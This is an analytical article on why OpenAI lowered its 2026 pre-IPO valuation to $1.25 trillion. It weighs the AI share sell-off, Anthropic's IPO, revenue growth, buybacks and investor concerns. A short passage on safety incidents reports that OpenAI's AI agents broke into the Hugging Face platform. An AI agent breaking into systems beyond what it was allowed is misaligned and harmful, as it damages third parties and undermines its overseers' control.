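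The selling continued on 29 October, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% after publishing its results. The next day the Nasdaq lost 2.9%, which left it 7.8% below its record close of 6 October, Dina reported. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, fell about 9% between 21 October and 6 November, according to the approximate running tickers on 24/7 Wall St.'s pages.

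Nvidia, one of OpenAI's largest backers, did much worse. Its shares fell 21.4% to $186.64 in the month to 6 November, according to Ehsan. In Japan, the Nikkei 225 index, which includes SoftBank, fell more than 4% in the week to 23 October.

OpenAI kept its price at $1.25 trillion throughout. If the price had followed the Nasdaq 100 down from 21 October, it would have been about $1.13 trillion when investors wired their money on 6 November. Investors had a good reason to buy fewer OpenAI shares, because listed AI companies had become cheaper while OpenAI had not. The sell-off therefore explains the smaller round better than it explains the lower price.

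### What happened to Anthropic's price?

If investors had turned against AI companies in general, they should have wanted to pay less for Anthropic too, and for a few weeks they did.

| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | $965 billion | Price investors paid in a private round |
| 29 September | Up to $2 trillion | Leaked draft prospectus |
| 23 October | About $1.5 trillion | Investors' reported discussions |
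| Early November | Nearer $1 trillion | One shareholder's suggestion |
| 18 November | About $1.5 trillion | IPO price of $83 a share |
| 19 November | About $1.75 trillion | First day's close of just over $97 |

A day after the news of OpenAI's cut, Young reported that investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic. Reuters had described the draft prospectus less than four weeks earlier, on 29 September. Measured from $2 trillion, Anthropic's drop was 25%, more than twice OpenAI's 10.7%.

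That comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, though, because $2 trillion was the top of CNBC's range for Anthropic's IPO. Expectations had fallen to the bottom of that range, $1.5 trillion, which is 14% below the middle. Young also connects the lower figure with slowing growth in Anthropic's revenue, which would be a reason for investors to mark down Anthropic regardless of what they thought of AI companies in general.

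In early November the Wall Street Journal reported doubts about even a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic. Several of the company's investors thought it unrealistic, and one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion, barely above the price in May, Deutscher writes.

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its proposed range, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed 17% above the IPO price, while major US indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

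At these prices, investors who bought at OpenAI's March price and those who bought at Anthropic's May price had made almost the same gain. Anthropic's IPO valuation was roughly $1.5 trillion, or about $1.42 trillion without the $81 billion of new money. Its $965 billion valuation in May probably included that round's new money, since subtracting $65 billion leaves a round $900 billion. On that assumption, Anthropic's price had risen about 47% since May, the same as OpenAI's rise since March to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's percentage is accurate only to within a few points because the $1.5 trillion is a rough figure, and the calculation ignores other shares issued since May.

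By the end of the first day's trading, Anthropic's gain since May had risen to about 72%. That first-day price may be misleading because Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company, and a fairly small group of eager buyers can push up the price when so few shares are available.

### Was Anthropic the better business?

Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and was growing faster. It took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, Stan reports, compared with about $12.4 billion at OpenAI. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion.

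These figures slightly overstate Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net. After a reduction of about 8% to adjust for this, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $15.6 billion, still more than one and a half times OpenAI's.

Deutscher compares growth of 1,127% at Anthropic with 77% at OpenAI, but Anthropic's figure covers a year and OpenAI's only a quarter. It is fairer to compare each company's third-quarter revenue with its own first-half revenue, because differences in accounting then largely cancel out. If a company's revenue were flat, its third quarter would equal 50% of its first half. The figure was about 81% for OpenAI and about 105% for Anthropic.

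OpenAI was still more expensive than Anthropic relative to sales. Its $1.25 trillion price was about 31 times third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, while Anthropic's IPO price was about 22 times. These multiples overstate the difference because much of OpenAI's growth came late in the quarter, but a fund that liked AI companies could easily prefer Anthropic at these prices.

Their losses are harder to compare. Dina reported in August that Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter while OpenAI's losses widened sharply. Anthropic's prospectus shows a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, far more than its revenue, but much of that came from a one-off charge.

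### Did private trades show a lower price for OpenAI?

In August, OpenAI bought almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026). When staff and early investors can sell shares in a private company, the prices they accept may show what buyers think it is worth between funding rounds. This deal did not test what the market would pay, because no outside investor took part and OpenAI reused its March valuation.

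The buyback made the autumn round cheaper for existing owners. OpenAI bought back about 10 million shares at March's share price, and in November it sold roughly 11 million new ones for $11 billion, at a price almost 50% higher. Together, the two deals raised about $4 billion net and left the number of shares nearly unchanged.

Nasdaq Private Market, which arranges trades in private shares, publishes its own estimate of OpenAI's price, and the Polymarket bet on a $1.25 trillion valuation depends on it. EconoTimes did not give the latest figure on 21 October, but the bet was still open, which suggests that the estimate had not yet reached $1.25 trillion. By then, OpenAI had been asking for $1.4 trillion for three weeks.

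If that reading is right, buyers could get existing shares for less than OpenAI was charging for new ones. Some discount is normal, since staff usually sell common shares. Estimates of private share prices can also lag behind the market when few shares change hands. So the open bet is weak evidence that $1.4 trillion was too high, and it cannot show whether the private price fell in October.

### Which worries about OpenAI affected the price?

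Investors had many reasons to worry about OpenAI in autumn 2026, but reporters linked only some of them to the funding round.

**Losses and cash use** have the clearest connection, because the Financial Times' December report said investors complained about OpenAI's spending and opaque finances. In August, Dina had already relayed a CNBC report that investors wanted a clearer picture of the finances before the IPO, and that some were nervous after several executives had left. OpenAI's projected cash use for 2026 also exceeded its expected revenue by about $10 billion. This is good evidence for why demand was weak at $1.25 trillion, but it does not show that investors raised the same complaints when they resisted $1.4 trillion.

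OpenAI also had **computing commitments** of more than $665 billion for chips and data centres, according to a July report by The Information that Deutscher cites. That is over 13 times its annualised revenue in September and more than half of the $1.25 trillion valuation. If revenue falls short, OpenAI may have to borrow or sell more shares on bad terms to pay its suppliers.

No report connects the $665 billion with the price cut. Young says investors were weighing the cost of sustaining the AI boom, which is a worry about the whole industry. Investors had also known since February roughly how much OpenAI planned to spend. This is a guess, but the commitments may have seemed riskier in October, when Meta and Nvidia were both warning about the supply of capital.

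**Competition for business customers** affected the timing of the round, since OpenAI was hurrying to raise money before Anthropic listed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted on 4 November that the company's business had slowed in the first half of the year. He said growth had picked up after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, partly because of its coding tools. Investors may well have thought Anthropic was winning this market, but nobody has reported that they asked for a lower price because of it.

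**Safety incidents** are the least likely cause of the October cut, because investors already knew about them when they first considered the $1.4 trillion price. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its $1.4 trillion target became public. Xinhua lists the cancellation among the reasons US shares fell on 29 September, together with a warning in Anthropic's draft prospectus that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but the Nasdaq lost only 0.09% that day.

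Safety came up in OpenAI's conversations with investors. In December, Friar named trust as one of investors' two main concerns. CFi.CN's account of her remarks mentions the Hugging Face break-in and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused or delayed training models for safety reasons. Because safety concerns apply to both companies, they don't easily explain why investors would mark down only OpenAI.

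### The case for a general markdown

The best evidence that the market affected OpenAI's round is the Financial Times' report of 30 October, which Dina relayed. Its sources said that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. No source links the round as directly to competition or safety. A week later, 金融界's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which draws on the New York Times' DealBook newsletter, reported that market turmoil that week had made the fundraising even harder.

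Other companies were also taking a lot of investors' money. SpaceX's IPO in June raised $85.7 billion in total, according to Inquisitr. That and Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing raised $167 billion in about five months. A fund that had bought both might have had little left for OpenAI, even if it thought $1.25 trillion was a fair price.

The timing weakens the case that investors marked down AI companies in general. OpenAI had lowered its price before most of the sell-off, and the reports about the market describe investors' later decisions to buy less. Anthropic's IPO is also evidence against a general markdown, because investors paid more than the company had first proposed.

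### The case for a markdown of OpenAI

The best evidence that investors marked down OpenAI alone is that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion the day before US indexes reached their seven-month lows, while OpenAI was still struggling to fill a much smaller round. Stan reports that Altman told the news site Semafor that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. If so, the unmet demand was for other companies' shares, or for OpenAI's at a lower price.

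Some of OpenAI's backers had become more cautious too. SoftBank has put about $65 billion into the company but was discussing an investment of only a few hundred million dollars in the new round, according to 金融界. Coatue was considering a similar sum, a small one for a firm that had been in talks to co-lead. The UAE investors were expected to contribute several billion dollars.

SoftBank's small contribution may have had more to do with its own finances than with OpenAI's price. Its last payment for the March round was due in October, so it could have thought the price was fair and still been unable to spend much more.

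The comparison with Anthropic is also flawed. IPO investors can read a detailed prospectus before buying and can usually sell their shares the next day. Investors in OpenAI's round had less information and would probably have to wait until at least 2027 to sell, so even those who thought equally well of both companies would want a discount on OpenAI's shares.

Most of this evidence dates from November, when the price had already fallen. Investors' earlier proposal of about $1.2 trillion is more useful for understanding October. They made it in mid-September, three weeks before the Nasdaq's record close, so they were unwilling to pay $1.4 trillion for OpenAI even while AI shares were still rising.
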